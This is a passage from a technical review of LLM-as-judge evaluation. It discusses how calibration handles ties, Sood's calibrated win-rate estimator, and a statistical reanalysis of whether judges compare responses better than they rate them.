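| Factuality | 53% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 50% | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 18% | 53.9% | 60.7% |

Majority voting declared too few ties on factuality (about 6% of pairs) and too many on translation (about 49%). Part of the improvement from calibration therefore comes from learning how common ties are. On factuality, always declaring a tie would have been right 53% of the time, only 3 points below the calibrated vote. The gains on mathematics and translation are harder to explain this way.

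Twenty labels were enough to beat majority voting in the two tasks that Dadkhahi and colleagues describe in detail, and the benefit of more labels leveled off after 60 to 80. But parameters fitted on translation rarely worked well on the chatbot tasks, or vice versa.

### Sood's calibrated win rate

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) estimates a win rate from soft preferences or from the margins between separate ratings. It uses a small labeled set to estimate m(z), the share of comparisons that A wins at margin z, counting ties as half a win. The estimated win rate is the average of m(z) over all prompts, including those without labels.

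In Sood's data, where ratings run from 0 to 1, the fitted curve was m(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−4.26z)), where z is A's margin over B. If A's margins on three prompts are 0.10, 0 and −0.05, the curve gives win probabilities of 60.5%, 50% and 44.7%, and the estimated win rate is their average, 51.7%. Counting one win, one tie and one loss would give 50%. The estimate is right on average if the curve holds for the systems and prompts being evaluated. Its error bars need to include the uncertainty in the curve.

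Sood argues that LLM judges are better at comparing responses than at measuring them, and supports this with the CJE Arena sample, public data from Landesberg's project on correcting judge scores. GPT-4.1-nano rated 480 responses, and GPT-5 provided the reference labels. The correlation between ratings and labels was only 0.390, and 61% of the ratings were exactly 0.85. But among pairs of responses with different ratings, the higher-rated response also had the higher label 73.6% of the time.

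The two results look different mainly because they are on different scales. All the preferences are derived from the same ratings, so they can't contain more information than the ratings do. If ratings and labels follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that they put two random responses in the same order is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.39, this is 63%. The observed figure was 64.1%, with tied ratings counted as half right. Leaving out the ties, which made up about 40% of the pairs, raises it to 73.6%. The judge therefore ordered the responses about as well as we would expect from its mediocre ratings. The rank correlation of 0.446 is only slightly higher than the ordinary one, so the ratings may preserve the order of the responses a little better than the distances between them.

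Sood also notes that the raw ratings predicted the labels slightly worse than always guessing the average label would have. A linear correction would fix this. The reported means and standard deviations imply a slope of about 0.67, which turns a rating of 0.85 into 0.76. But the typical error would fall only from 0.23 to 0.21, because most of it is noise, which also affects the preferences derived from the ratings.

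Most of the pairs also compare answers to different prompts, whereas a win rate is computed only from answers to the same prompt. In 49 of Sood's labeled pairs, both responses answered the same prompt, and the judge gave them equal ratings in 23. The higher-rated response was better in 22 of the other 26 pairs, or 84.6%. However, the judge was right on all 18 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response and on only four of the remaining eight.

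We need a judge's direct preferences as well as its ratings to test whether it is better at comparing than at rating. Landesberg's comparison of the two formats with GPT-5, described earlier, supports Sood's conclusion much better than the CJE Arena reanalysis does, though only for one judge.
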